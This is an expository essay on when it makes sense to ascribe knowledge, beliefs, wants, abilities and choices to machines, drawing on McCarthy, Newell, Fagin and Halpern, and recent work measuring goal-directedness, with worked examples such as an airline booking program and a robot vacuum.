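Fagin and colleagues illustrate the definition with two machines, a sender and a receiver. The sender has to communicate one bit, either 0 or 1, over a line that may lose any message. It sends the bit in every round until it gets an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement in every later round.

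The sender's local state consists of the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived, so it has four possible local states. The receiver has three, because it has received nothing, a 0 or a 1. These could be combined in 12 ways, but only six of the combinations can occur. If the bit is 1, they are:

| What has happened | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state |
|---|---|---|
| No message has arrived | 1, no acknowledgement | Nothing received |
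| The bit has arrived | 1, no acknowledgement | 1 received |
| An acknowledgement has arrived | 1, acknowledged | 1 received |

There are three more for a bit of 0.

At first, the receiver doesn't know the bit, because having received nothing is compatible with both 0 and 1. When the 1 arrives, the receiver knows the bit, because the bit is 1 in every possible global state in which the receiver has received a 1. But the sender's local state hasn't changed and is compatible with both the first and second rows of the table, so the sender doesn't know whether the receiver knows the bit.

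When an acknowledgement arrives, the sender enters a local state that occurs only in the third row, where the receiver has the bit. The sender therefore knows that the receiver knows the bit, and it can stop sending. The receiver's state is the same in the second and third rows, so it doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived. Even if messages stop coming, the line may be losing them, so the receiver has to keep sending acknowledgements forever.

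The sender's knowledge also depends on the receiver's program. Suppose someone replaces the receiver with a faulty model that sends acknowledgements whether or not it has the bit. An acknowledgement would then no longer be enough for the sender to know that the receiver knows the bit, although nothing in the sender has changed.

The sender could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then wouldn't know whether this new message had arrived. Halpern and Moses show how serious the problem is with a well-known puzzle about two generals, A and B, who will win only if they attack together. Neither will attack unless sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. For example, one message may let A know that B knows of the plan, and the next may let B know that A knows this.

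No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the plan, so zero messages aren't enough. Suppose some number k isn't enough but k + 1 is. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived, so he would also attack if it got lost. Since the generals always attack together, the other would too. But then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

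This illustrates one of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing mental qualities, which is that doing so may give us general statements that no finite number of simulations could. An engineer could simulate thousands of ways of exchanging messages and still not know whether the next one would work. She can learn that none will work by reasoning about what each side can know.

### Knowing everything that follows

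Under the definition, machines know far more than they can use. Everything a component knows is true in every possible global state compatible with its local state. The logical consequences of what it knows are also true in all those states, so the component knows them too, however hard they are to work out. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical omniscience.

Fagin and colleagues point out that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a winning strategy. Under the definition, though, any program that knows the rules also knows the answer. So the programs that McCarthy said have almost no general beliefs about chess would know the most important general fact about it.

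For another example, suppose a computer stores a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes. The number has the same two factors in every possible global state in which the computer stores it, so the computer knows what they are. But some common encryption methods are secure only because ordinary computers can't find such factors in any reasonable time.

Under this definition, machines also have knowledge about their own knowledge. What a component knows depends only on its local state, so if it knows p, it knows p in every global state compatible with that local state. It therefore knows that it knows p. By the same reasoning, if it doesn't know p, it knows that it doesn't. Before anything arrives, the receiver in the example knows that it doesn't know the bit, although this knowledge consists only of having an empty memory. McCarthy refused to ascribe beliefs about beliefs to a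 thermostat, but under this definition a thermostat that knows the room is too cold also knows that it knows this, and so on without end.

Fagin and colleagues consider it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires". The definition also ascribes knowledge to a stone that never changes. The stone has only one local state, which is compatible with every possible global state. The truths of logic hold in all of these global states, so the stone knows every truth of logic. Under McCarthy's economy rule, the same stone has no beliefs.

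Those who proposed the definition defend it by saying that the knowledge is external. The person analysing the system ascribes it to the components, and nobody assumes that the components work it out or can answer questions about it. This defence is reasonable as long as everyone remembers it. An engineer who says that the sender knows the receiver has the bit means only that the sender's state guarantees that the receiver has it, and that a designer can safely build the sender to stop at that point.

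But we learn less about the machine from such an ascription than we would about a person. If we hear that a woman knows the factors of a number, we expect her to be able to write them down. Dennett's sheik, who owns an encyclopaedia he can't read, is much like the computer with the 600-digit number.

The definition works much better for statements about what a machine doesn't know. If the receiver's local state is compatible with both 0 and 1, no program could reliably produce the right bit from that state. We can conclude the same about a person who has no information about the bit. So the definition is safest for showing that a machine can't do something, as in the puzzle of the generals. When it implies that a machine knows something, we still have to check whether the machine can access the information.

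### Repairs and what they cost

Fagin and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid logical omniscience. The simplest is to list the sentences that a component knows and say that it knows nothing else. A computer that stores a 600-digit number then doesn't know the number's factors unless they are on the list. But the list could include "The drive is broken and the quota is gone" and omit "The quota is gone". We could then no longer infer one piece of knowledge from another, which was a large part of the reason for ascribing knowledge. And if only stored sentences may go on the list, the sender and receiver know nothing, because they store no sentences.

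A compromise is to keep the original definition but add awareness as a second condition. A component then explicitly knows p if its local state rules out p being false and it is aware of p. The computer can then be aware of the number without being aware of any sentence that gives its factors. However, someone has to decide what each component is aware of. If they can choose any sentences, the result can be as arbitrary as a list. If they decide that a component is aware of every sentence it has the vocabulary to express, a chess program that can express "White can force a win" again counts as knowing that sentence if it is true.

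Another approach adds impossible worlds, which are imaginary states that break the laws of logic or arithmetic. If the computer's local state is compatible with an impossible world in which the number has different factors, the computer doesn't know the real ones. This gives the right answer, but the system can never be in such a state. The original definition was useful to engineers because it identified which real situations a machine's state excludes. We would now also have to decide which impossible situations the state fails to exclude, and apparently we could do so only by first deciding what the machine knows.

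A fourth repair, local reasoning, divides a component into parts that don't always combine their information. This suits Ruth's time-sharing system quite well. Suppose a technician has repaired the tape drive and the system has recorded this in its maintenance log, but the part that schedules programs uses a different table, which still lists the drive as out of order. If the log records only repairs that have happened, the whole system's local state guarantees that the drive is working. By the original definition, the system therefore knows that the drive works, but it still refuses Ruth's program because it believes that the drive doesn't work.

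With local reasoning, we can say that the maintenance part knows about the repair and the scheduling part doesn't. But we need to know the system well enough to divide it in the right place, and Ruth doesn't know it that well. Each part is also still treated as knowing everything that follows from its own information.

The algorithmic repair comes closest to what we usually mean by knowledge. A component knows p if the procedure it uses to answer questions returns yes for p when started from the component's local state. The chess program then doesn't know whether White has a winning strategy, because its procedure can't work this out. We have to restrict this definition to procedures that give no wrong answers, or a faulty program would know things that are false. We also have to say how long the procedure may run, because a computer that would need a million years to find the factors of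 a large number doesn't know them in any practical sense.

The main drawback of the algorithmic definition is that we have to know something about the procedure. With the original definition, an engineer can work out what a component knows from its possible states, before anyone has decided how the component will use them, but with the algorithmic one she has to read the program or test it. This may not matter much to someone like Ruth, who has been testing the system anyway. If she tells the operator that the scheduler doesn't know about the repair, he can update the table.

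## Ascribing wants, abilities and choices

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy imagines someone saying of a machine, "It knows I want a reservation to Boston ..." He asks when such a complaint might be legitimate. This case is harder than the thermostat because it concerns what the machine can do and what it has chosen, as well as what it believes.

Suppose Tom asks an airline's reservation program for a seat on Friday evening's flight to Boston. The flight has four empty seats, but the program offers him a flight on Saturday morning instead. The airline has set it to keep the last four seats on every flight for passengers who have missed a connection.

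The first part of the complaint means that the program has correct information about what Tom wants and can act on it. The program offered him another flight to Boston, which is evidence for this. If it had offered him a flight to Austin, we would suspect that it had recorded the wrong city.

The second part is the claim that a seat is available and that the program has the means to book it. We would have good evidence for this if the program booked one of the four seats for someone else a minute later. It would be false if the airline had sold every seat, or if the program had lost its connection to the airline's records.

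When Tom says "It won't," he means that the program's goals, rather than a lack of information or ability, will keep him from getting the seat. The best evidence for this would be that the outcome changes when the goals do. If the airline drops its rule and the program then sells Tom the Friday seat, he was right about the reason.

The distinctions matter to Tom because they call for different remedies. If the program doesn't know what he wants, he should repeat his request. If it can't book the seat, he should look for another flight. If it can but won't, he needs to find someone at the airline who can override the rule.

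### Fitting wants and beliefs together

We ascribe goals to the program by assuming that it does what it thinks will achieve them, which is McCarthy's principle of rationality. In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1980) gives a more detailed version, in which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell writes "knows" where McCarthy writes "believes", but the difference is small because Newell treats all such knowledge as fallible and accepts that philosophers would call it belief.

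In Newell's sense, an agent selects every action that leads to its goal, so a selected action is only a candidate. If the agent has two goals, it keeps only the actions that serve both. Suppose the reservation program wants to get Tom to Boston by noon on Saturday and to keep four seats free on each flight. Friday's flight and Saturday's early flight would both get him there in time, but only the early flight, which is half empty, would also leave four seats free, so the program offers him that one.

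But if the early flight were also down to its last four seats, no action would serve both goals, and we couldn't predict from these rules what the program will do. We could add preferences between goals, or ways of dealing with risk, but Newell thinks that no such additions will cover every situation. He illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is the princess's beautiful rival, whom he will have to marry. The princess knows what is behind each door and signals to him which to open, but the story ends without revealing her choice. Newell says that we couldn't determine it even from a complete account of what she knew.

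He therefore calls this kind of description radically incomplete. To predict some behaviour, we have to look at how the program works. He still holds that knowledge and goals belong to a real level of organisation in computer systems, above the level of programs. For Dennett, such levels depend on the stance an observer takes.

Even when the principle does give a prediction, we can seldom work out what to ascribe from one action. If we assume that the program wants to sell every seat, its refusal suggests that it believes Friday's flight is full. If we assume that it knows about the four seats, the refusal suggests that it doesn't want to sell them to Tom. McCarthy writes in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* that we generally can't define mental concepts one at a time, because they "form a system that we fit as a whole to phenomena". He compares them to electrons and quarks in physics.

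More behaviour can help. If Tom asks how many seats are left on Friday and the program answers "four", we can rule out the belief that the flight is full, unless we also want to say that the program is lying. (The swapped beliefs and goals of the car-park barrier were a case where more behaviour of the same kind didn't help.)

### Wants that explain nothing

The principle of rationality doesn't restrict which goals a system may have, so we can make the principle fit any behavior by inventing goals. We can say that the program refused Tom because it wanted to refuse him. If it had sold him the seat, we could have said that it wanted to make the sale.

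We learn little about a booking program by ascribing to it a separate want about each person who asks for a seat. If ten people ask for seats on Friday's flight, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of acceptance and refusal. We can choose wants to fit any of them, so nothing the program does could show that we were wrong. But suppose we ascribe only the want to keep the last four seats for people who have missed a connection and to sell the rest to whoever asks. Once we know how many seats are left, who has missed a connection and in what order people ask, only one pattern fits that want.

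Newell makes a similar point about formal theories that give an agent a preference for every choice it could face. These theories always determine an action, but he says that this move "actually abandons the enterprise", because they no longer explain the action by what the agent knows about how to reach its goals.

An ascribed want helps us predict behaviour only if it stays much the same from one situation to the next. Newell describes goals as relatively stable and says that we can infer them from behaviour, while much of what an agent knows is about surroundings that we can observe too. We can therefore infer the goals of an airline's booking program from Monday's bookings, look up how many seats are free on Tuesday, and predict whom it will turn away. Goals can change, for example if the airline suspends a booking rule over Christmas. But if we say that a goal has changed, we should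 be able to point to evidence besides the behaviour we are trying to explain, such as an instruction from the airline.

McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions applies to goals too, since he treats them as a kind of belief. It favours ascribing one general want over ten particular ones. However, this relies on his informal advice. His formal economy rule can't compare the two ascriptions, because the ten particular wants don't include the general one.

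The most convincing evidence for a want is often what a system does when its usual method fails. Suppose the program loses its connection to the airline's records while booking Tom's Saturday seat. A program that only follows a booking routine will resend the same message. Another program might try to book the seat through a partner airline and, if that failed too, ask a clerk to telephone. As with the dog that wants to go out, a single want explains these different actions much better than a list of routines.

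In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy considers the word "tries" important for machines that have many ways of achieving a goal, perhaps including some we don't know about. If we can't predict what a machine will do next, but will be able to explain it afterwards by a goal, he thinks we have to say that the machine is trying to achieve the goal. He used the word more freely in 1979, when he said that the controller with the stuck valve "tried" to turn off the water. The controller had only one method, so he could have said that it signalled the valve to close.

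A program that doesn't find another route may still have the want, because it may not know about the partner airline. But if we explain every such failure by ignorance, the explanation can become as empty as an invented want. We should check whether the program books other passengers through the partner airline. If it does so every day, ignorance is a poor explanation of why it didn't for Tom.

### Concepts that exist only in a simplified theory

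Tom's complaint implies that the program could have sold him the Friday seat. It didn't, so a complete record of what happened inside the computer won't contain the sale. Sentences about what would have happened in other circumstances are called counterfactuals, and it is hard to say what makes them true. McCarthy's solution is to define concepts such as ability and choice relative to an approximate theory, a simplified theory of part of the world. They can have a definite meaning within that theory even if they have none outside it.

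He starts with a detailed theory T, whose states we call s. For the reservation program, s could be the contents of the computer's entire memory. The simplified theory T′ has states s′, which might include only what the program believes about the seats, what it has decided, and whether its connection is working. The two theories are related as follows:

- atp(s,T′) means that the simplified theory applies when the world is in state s. It stops applying to the program during a power cut, for example.
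- corr(s,s′) means that s′ is a simplified description corresponding to s. Whenever T′ applies, there is at least one such s′. Millions of different memory states may correspond to the same s′.
- Some functions appear in both theories and must agree, so if corr(s,s′) then f1(s) = f1′(s′). For example, both theories should agree on whether the program has sold Tom a ticket.
- The simplified theory may also have functions, such as g1′(s′), that don't correspond to any function of s. An example might be what the program would have done if it had decided differently.

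To define this last function for the detailed theory too, we would have to say exactly which parts of the memory would have been different. For example, we would have to decide whether the record of the program's reasons would have changed along with its decision. McCarthy says such definitions will often seem arbitrary, because people have used the concept only within the simplified theory.

McCarthy considers the numerical approximations of physics untypical, and even misleading as a model for this kind of approximation. His *Notes on Approximate Theories* (1980) describes theories whose states give only part of the world's state, and whose causal laws sometimes don't determine what happens next. Such a theory may even imply that it will stop applying after a while.

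### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

McCarthy explains counterfactuals with a small theory that has three quantities, x, y and z. A fourth quantity, u, depends on them by the equation u = f(x,y,z), where f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. Currently x, y and z are all 1, so u is 3. The counterfactual "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true within the theory, because "if x were 2" means changing x to 2 and leaving y and z alone.

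This works because the states of the theory form a Cartesian product, so we can combine any value of x with any values of y and z. In the world, the variables may not be independent, and someone may object that if x were really 2, y would be 3. McCarthy doesn't give a formula for f, but f(x,y,z) = 2x + yz fits his two values. With this formula, u would be 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, not 5. Economic arguments often take this form. One person says that the plane would be full if the fare were lower, and another replies that a rival airline would then have lowered its fare too.

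McCarthy's more realistic example is a conversation between two ski instructors about a student who fell. The first says the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees on the turn. The second says the real trouble was that he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right.

The film shows the instructors how the student was standing. He never bent his knees for the turn, so they use a theory of skiing that they both accept to work out what would have happened if he had. McCarthy thinks this reasoning may be quite rigorous. He contrasts it with Lewis's approach, which explains counterfactuals by what happens in the possible worlds most like ours. The instructors don't need to imagine an entire world in which the student leaned differently.

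McCarthy's *Definitions Relative to an Approximate Theory* (1975) gives an earlier version of the example. In it, the instructors treat the skier's will, his body and the slope as interacting automata, which are simple machines that send each other signals. To ask what would have happened if he had bent his knees, we replace the signals from his will to his body with different ones. McCarthy says the answer has practical importance because it may determine what the skier should practise next, but he adds that the theory may not be complete enough to provide it.

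Even a good theory may let us change one thing at a time only within limits. A skier can bend his knees a little without moving his weight, but probably not if he crouches right down. In his notes for *Concepts Meaningful in Approximate Theories* (1980), McCarthy accepts Hayes's suggestion that a Cartesian structure may exist only locally. The same notes contain an extreme example, a theory in which "if 4 were prime, 2 × 4 would be prime" is false. The theory gives this conditional a truth value even though there is no possible world in which 4 is prime. McCarthy doesn't describe the theory, but it could keep the rule that multiplying two whole numbers greater than 1 never gives a prime.

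### What a machine can do, intends to do and does freely

The method for the skier also gives "can" a meaning, which McCarthy and Hayes had worked out in 1969. We imagine disconnecting the program's outputs and sending our own signals instead. The program can sell Tom the Friday seat if some sequence of those signals would book it. It *will* sell him the seat if it sends such a sequence when left connected. Even if someone could prove from the listing that it never will, this wouldn't contradict the claim that it can. So it makes sense to say that a deterministic machine can do something but won't.

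But whether a machine can do something depends on where we disconnect it. Newell's example is a chess program that "can't avoid the tie" because it doesn't know that a game can end in a draw if the same position keeps recurring. If we choose the program's moves for it, we may well find a legal move that avoids the repetition, so in that sense it can avoid the tie. Newell means that no amount of processing by the program as it stands would lead it to select such a move. We use both senses when we talk about people. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can open it in the sense that they are able to turn the dial to the right numbers, but can't in the sense that they don't know which numbers to choose.

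McCarthy calls a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different with different intentions. The reservation program acts deliberately if it turns Tom away because of the rule about the last four seats. If it fails to answer him because the power has gone off, the failure isn't deliberate, since different intentions wouldn't have changed it.

The definition relies on intentions, which McCarthy finds hard to define. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he says that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He offers this as one axiom about intention rather than a definition. The philosopher David Armstrong also wanted to require a commitment to perform the action one way or another, and McCarthy thinks there may be room for several versions. In 1983 he gives a simpler criterion, under which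 a machine intends an action if we can regard it as believing that it will attempt the action.

Suppose the program has scheduled itself to put any unused seats on sale at six o'clock, and we know that a technician will switch it off at five. The program intends to sell the seats by the 1983 criterion, even though it will be off by then. The 1979 axiom lets us infer an intention only if the program also believes that it could keep the seats. Armstrong would ask what the program would do if its first attempt to put them on sale failed.

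McCarthy's more exact definition of a free action applies within a theory that ascribes beliefs to a machine and in which the machine does what it believes will advance its goals. A belief of the form "I should do X now" leads the machine to do X. The action was free if the machine would not have done X had this belief been changed to "I shouldn't do X now".

On this definition, the program turned Tom away freely if changing its belief "I should turn Tom away now" would have got him the seat. If the flight had been full, the program would have had to turn him away whatever it believed it should do, so the action would have been forced.

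For the definition to apply, the program needs a state we can describe as a belief about what it should do. McCarthy's thermostat has none, since it only has beliefs about the room. There would also be little reason to ascribe such a belief to a simple reservation program that printed a refusal whenever four seats remained. But a different program might list its options, compare their consequences and store its choice before acting on it. A programmer could then test it much more directly than anyone could test a person, by stopping it at that point, changing the stored choice, letting it continue and seeing whether Tom gets his seat.

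McCarthy thinks a program of this kind must treat its own options as open while it is choosing, much as people do. It must also treat another machine's choices as open unless it knows in detail how that machine works and what state it is in. Tom is in a similar position when he deals with the reservation program, though an engineer who has the program's listing and a copy of its memory is not.

None of this makes the program responsible for Tom's disappointment. McCarthy says that praise and blame are a separate matter. A theory of praise and blame would need at least one moral axiom that isn't just a statement of physical fact, and would have to ascribe to the machine beliefs about other people's welfare. No machine of the time had such beliefs, and he doubted that anyone should build a machine that we could judge morally.

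### Can't or won't?

A clerk at the airline might disagree with Tom and say that the program *can't* sell him the seat, because the last four are for passengers who have missed a connection. She and Tom agree about what happened, but Tom counts the rule among the program's goals, which could have been different while everything else stayed the same. The clerk treats it as a fixed fact, like the number of seats on the plane. So whether the program made a choice seems to depend on who is describing it.

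McCarthy replies by separating questions within a theory from the question of whether to accept the theory. Whether a different belief about what to do would have led to a sale is a technical question within Tom's theory, and the clerk can agree with Tom about the answer even if she rejects his theory. They can argue separately about whether to describe the program in terms of beliefs and goals.

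The choice between theories needn't be arbitrary, because a theory has to fit many facts besides the one in dispute. The ski instructors' theory has to fit all the other students they have taught. Tom's theory predicts that the program will sell him one of the last four seats if the airline suspends the rule at Christmas. The clerk can explain this by saying that the program has gained a new ability, but its connection and its way of booking seats haven't changed, so Tom's explanation seems better. McCarthy later wrote that regarding a concept as approximate is different from regarding it as fully defined by nature or by human convention.

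Some disagreements will remain, since two theories may fit the facts equally well and still differ about what a machine can do. McCarthy, in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, holds that approximate predicates can't have complete if-and-only-if definitions. We can refine some approximate concepts by learning more, but others only by adding to their definitions. The chess program can avoid the tie in one sense and not in another, which is probably a case of the second kind, where we need to say which sense we mean rather than learn more about the program.

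The objection also applies to people. When a shop assistant refuses a refund, we say that she can't give one if we treat the shop's policy as a fixed limit, and that she won't if we treat it as something she has chosen to follow. So dependence on a theory isn't a reason to think that "can" and "won't" give different information about the program. Someone who believes that human choices are real whatever theory we use will reject McCarthy's account of them, but must then reject it for people as well as machines.

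### Liking, love and hate

If Tom adds that the program won't give him the seat because it doesn't like him, he claims more than its behaviour supports. To like anyone in McCarthy's sense, the program would need a concept of that person's welfare. Even its rule for passengers who have missed a connection doesn't require this, because the program only needs a record of who has missed one. If it could work out that an exhausted passenger would be better off in a hotel than on a late flight, we would have some reason to say it had a concept of her welfare.

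In a note, McCarthy explains why he thinks machines could be intelligent without love or hate. He says human intellectual structure comes largely from the problems people face, so a machine or a Martian facing similar problems would need a similar structure. But he thinks human motives have many accidental features that a Martian might lack and that programmers would not want to copy. He doesn't argue for this view. In 1983 he added that giving machines emotions would be a bad idea, because people already have enough trouble working out their duties to each other and to animals.

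He didn't always apply the same caution to other words. One of his examples of the intentional stance is that a store's billing computer wants a customer to pay, and so "intends to frighten me by sending me threatening letters". If liking someone requires a concept of their welfare, intending to frighten someone should require a concept of fear. A computer can send a sterner letter after each month of non-payment without that concept. It is enough to say that it wants the customer to pay and believes that he hasn't. Whoever wrote the letters more plausibly intended to frighten the customer.

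## Checking the mental description against a plainer one

McCarthy's economy rule compares one set of ascribed beliefs with another, so we can't use it to decide whether a light switch has any beliefs at all. To decide that, we have to compare the mental description of the switch with one that mentions no beliefs or goals. Researchers have since found several ways to calculate at least part of this comparison.

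A robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery crosses a flat and arrives at its charger. On the way it comes to 20 places where it could turn left or right. We might say that it wants to reach the charger and usually knows the way. Suppose this goal model gives each turn that the cleaner actually took a probability of 0.8. A reflex model says only that the cleaner turns at random when something blocks its path, so it gives each turn a probability of 0.5. The goal model makes the whole journey more probable by a factor of

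0.8²⁰ / 0.5²⁰ = 1.6²⁰ ≈ 12,000.

This factor is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply it by the odds we would have given the goal before watching to get the odds now. If we started with odds of only 1 to 1,000, they are now about 12 to 1.

But a third model is possible, a lookup rule such as "Keep the wall on your right". In this flat the wall happens to lead to the charger, so the rule also gives each turn a probability of 0.8, and the likelihood ratio between the goal and the rule is 1. If we favoured the rule by 1,000 to 1 at the start, we still should, because our evidence favoured the goal only over random turning. Watching the same journey every day for a year would not change those odds.

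Moving the charger would help distinguish the goal model from the rule. Suppose that at ten turns on the new route the wall leads one way and the charger lies the other way, and the cleaner heads for the charger each time. The goal model gives each of these turns a probability of 0.8 and the rule gives each 0.2, so the ratio is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The odds of 1 to 1,000 for the goal model become about 1,000 to 1. The answer therefore depends on our prior odds, which plain rivals we think of, and which situations we have observed.

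### What a mental description rules out

A goal model can outperform a plainer model only if it makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) sets out to formalise the way of modelling agents that McCarthy and Newell suggested. It ascribes beliefs, preferences and a decision strategy to an agent, and these together determine what the agent does. We infer them from the agent's actions.

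One strategy is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst possible result is best. Suppose a delivery robot can take a bridge, which takes 10 minutes if it is open and 60 if it is closed, or a tunnel, which always takes 25. We assume the robot prefers to arrive early and uses maximin. If it takes the tunnel, it must think the bridge may be closed. If it takes the bridge, it must believe the bridge is open.

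We can infer these beliefs only because we assumed a strategy. A robot that used maximax, choosing the action with the best possible result, would take the bridge whenever it thought the bridge might be open. We could then infer much less about its beliefs from seeing it on the bridge.

In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz gave two axioms about an agent's choices that pick out the behaviours maximin can describe compactly. *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria* has similar theorems for other strategies, including maximax, and conditions under which we can ascribe beliefs to a maximin agent. This kind of mental description fits an agent exactly when its choices satisfy the axioms, but a list of reflexes may fit the same choices. The only hint of a comparison between the two descriptions is that the maximin one is compact,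 which saves us from listing what the agent does in every situation.

Every system fits some mental description if we don't restrict the goals and beliefs we can ascribe to it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) start with a full account of how a system would respond to any series of inputs. They then look for pairs of imaginary surroundings and a definition of success for which those responses would give the best chance of succeeding at least once. Each such pair is a permissible way to ascribe beliefs and a goal to the system. The imaginary surroundings needn't resemble the real ones, because they represent where the system "believes" itself to be.

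Every system has at least one permissible ascription, though it may be trivial. We can always ascribe a goal that nothing the system does will affect, since any behaviour is then as good as any other. If the system is deterministic, we can also say it believes that it is in surroundings where doing anything else would end all hope of success, which makes its actual behaviour the only best one. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an ascription would ever be a useful explanation, and it resembles inventing a want to match each thing a booking program does. If a system acts at random, its behaviour can't be the only best one, because each of the fixed behaviours it mixes would do just as well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, gives the proofs.

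The framework also shows how an action can mislead us about a belief. In a case adapted from it, a robot has to ring a doorbell at least once. There is a 90% chance that it has already done so, but it can't hear the bell. If the bell has rung, only the left button works, and if it hasn't, only the right one does. The robot should press the right button, because pressing a button matters only if the bell hasn't rung. Someone watching might conclude that the robot believes the right button works, although it may think this only 10% likely.

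McGregor and colleagues say that their framework can't yet rank the permissible ascriptions. It also doesn't distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, the same problem that logical omniscience caused for theories of knowledge. They present their result on deterministic systems as a challenge to anyone who hopes to recognise an agent from its behaviour alone.

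### Agents, devices and chance

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the kind of comparison we made for the vacuum cleaner. Its method takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and compares two explanations of it. One is a weighted mixture of devices, which are rules that turn inputs directly into outputs. The other is a weighted mixture of agents, each of which picks the best actions for some goal, apart from occasional errors. The calculation starts at even odds between the two and gives the probability that the system is an agent.

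The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described as an agent whose goal was to reach one of the balloons, or as a device that reacted only to its last move and to what was in front of it. A device could face 24 contexts, with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic device rules, compared with four goals.

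The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave to the triangle's path, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
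| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The slow journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect journey to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon outweighs the wasted steps.

The random path shows that the better of two models may still be poor. A rule that gave each direction a probability of 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which beats both mixtures. The 12 to 1 result in favour of a device therefore shows only that the agents did worse.

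The result for another path depends heavily on which agents we allow. The triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for the green one. Agents with a single fixed goal fitted this path much worse than devices did, scoring 92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better. Adding agents that sometimes change their goal improved the agent score to 30.3, much better than the device score. We still can't invent goals freely, because every change of goal lowers the probability that the agent mixture gives to the path, and a system that changed its goal at every step would soon look like a device again.

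The weights inside each mixture also matter. For the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a description's weight for each extra bit it takes to write down. This partly answers the challenge from McGregor and colleagues. A goal such as "make exactly these 20 turns" is allowed, but it takes about as long to state as the list of turns, so describing the system as an agent with that goal has no advantage over describing it as a device.

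Even so, length alone doesn't produce a neutral prior. A long enough device rule can contain a program for working out the best way to reach a goal. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the fixed length of the program, which limits how much better the agent description can ever score. If the prior also penalises computing time, the bias may go the other way, because the penalty counts the devices' calculations but not the agents'. Almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate, but no observation of the triangle could show whether doubling is right.

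They accept that the result is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. That seems to explain why people have argued about thermostats for so long.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To compute it, we need the system's policy (how likely it is to take each action in each situation), a goal we suspect it has, and an environment in which we can run other policies. For each possible level of success at the goal, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it. The score is how much better the most predictive of these policies predicts the system's actions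 than pure guessing does.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, while guessing at random gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 because it is just as predictable, though we could mark its score as negative.

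The vacuum cleaner's odds of 12,000 to 1 are much higher than this average predicts, because every turn in that example went the way the goal model favoured. A cleaner that took the favoured turn 80% of the time would typically do so at 16 places out of 20. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47, and prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 1 to 21, still against the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid, where a simulated agent had to get from one top corner to the other without going over a cliff along the top row. A wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The agent's MEG for the intended goal was 2.4 when they made 10% of its moves random, 0.2 at 50% and 0.008 at 90%.

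In a second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and then four squares in each direction from the corner. The best policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The scores mostly fell because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it, although the last score rose again. When the researchers then let the method search for the goal that fitted best, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always made for the nearest squares even when the goal region was large. Anyone ascribing a want to this agent should therefore say that it wants to reach those squares, not the whole region its designers rewarded.

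MEG compares the mental description with chance, which is a weak rival. A vacuum cleaner that reaches its charger by following a wall gets the same score as one that navigates there by the same route. By my calculation, in the simplest case, a light switch that always gives us what we ask for scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

The score also depends on which goals we consider. Any deterministic system gets the maximum if we say its goal is to perform the actions it performs, so we have to look for goals about something else, such as where it ends up. If we never think of the goal it is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

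### Changing what the actions do

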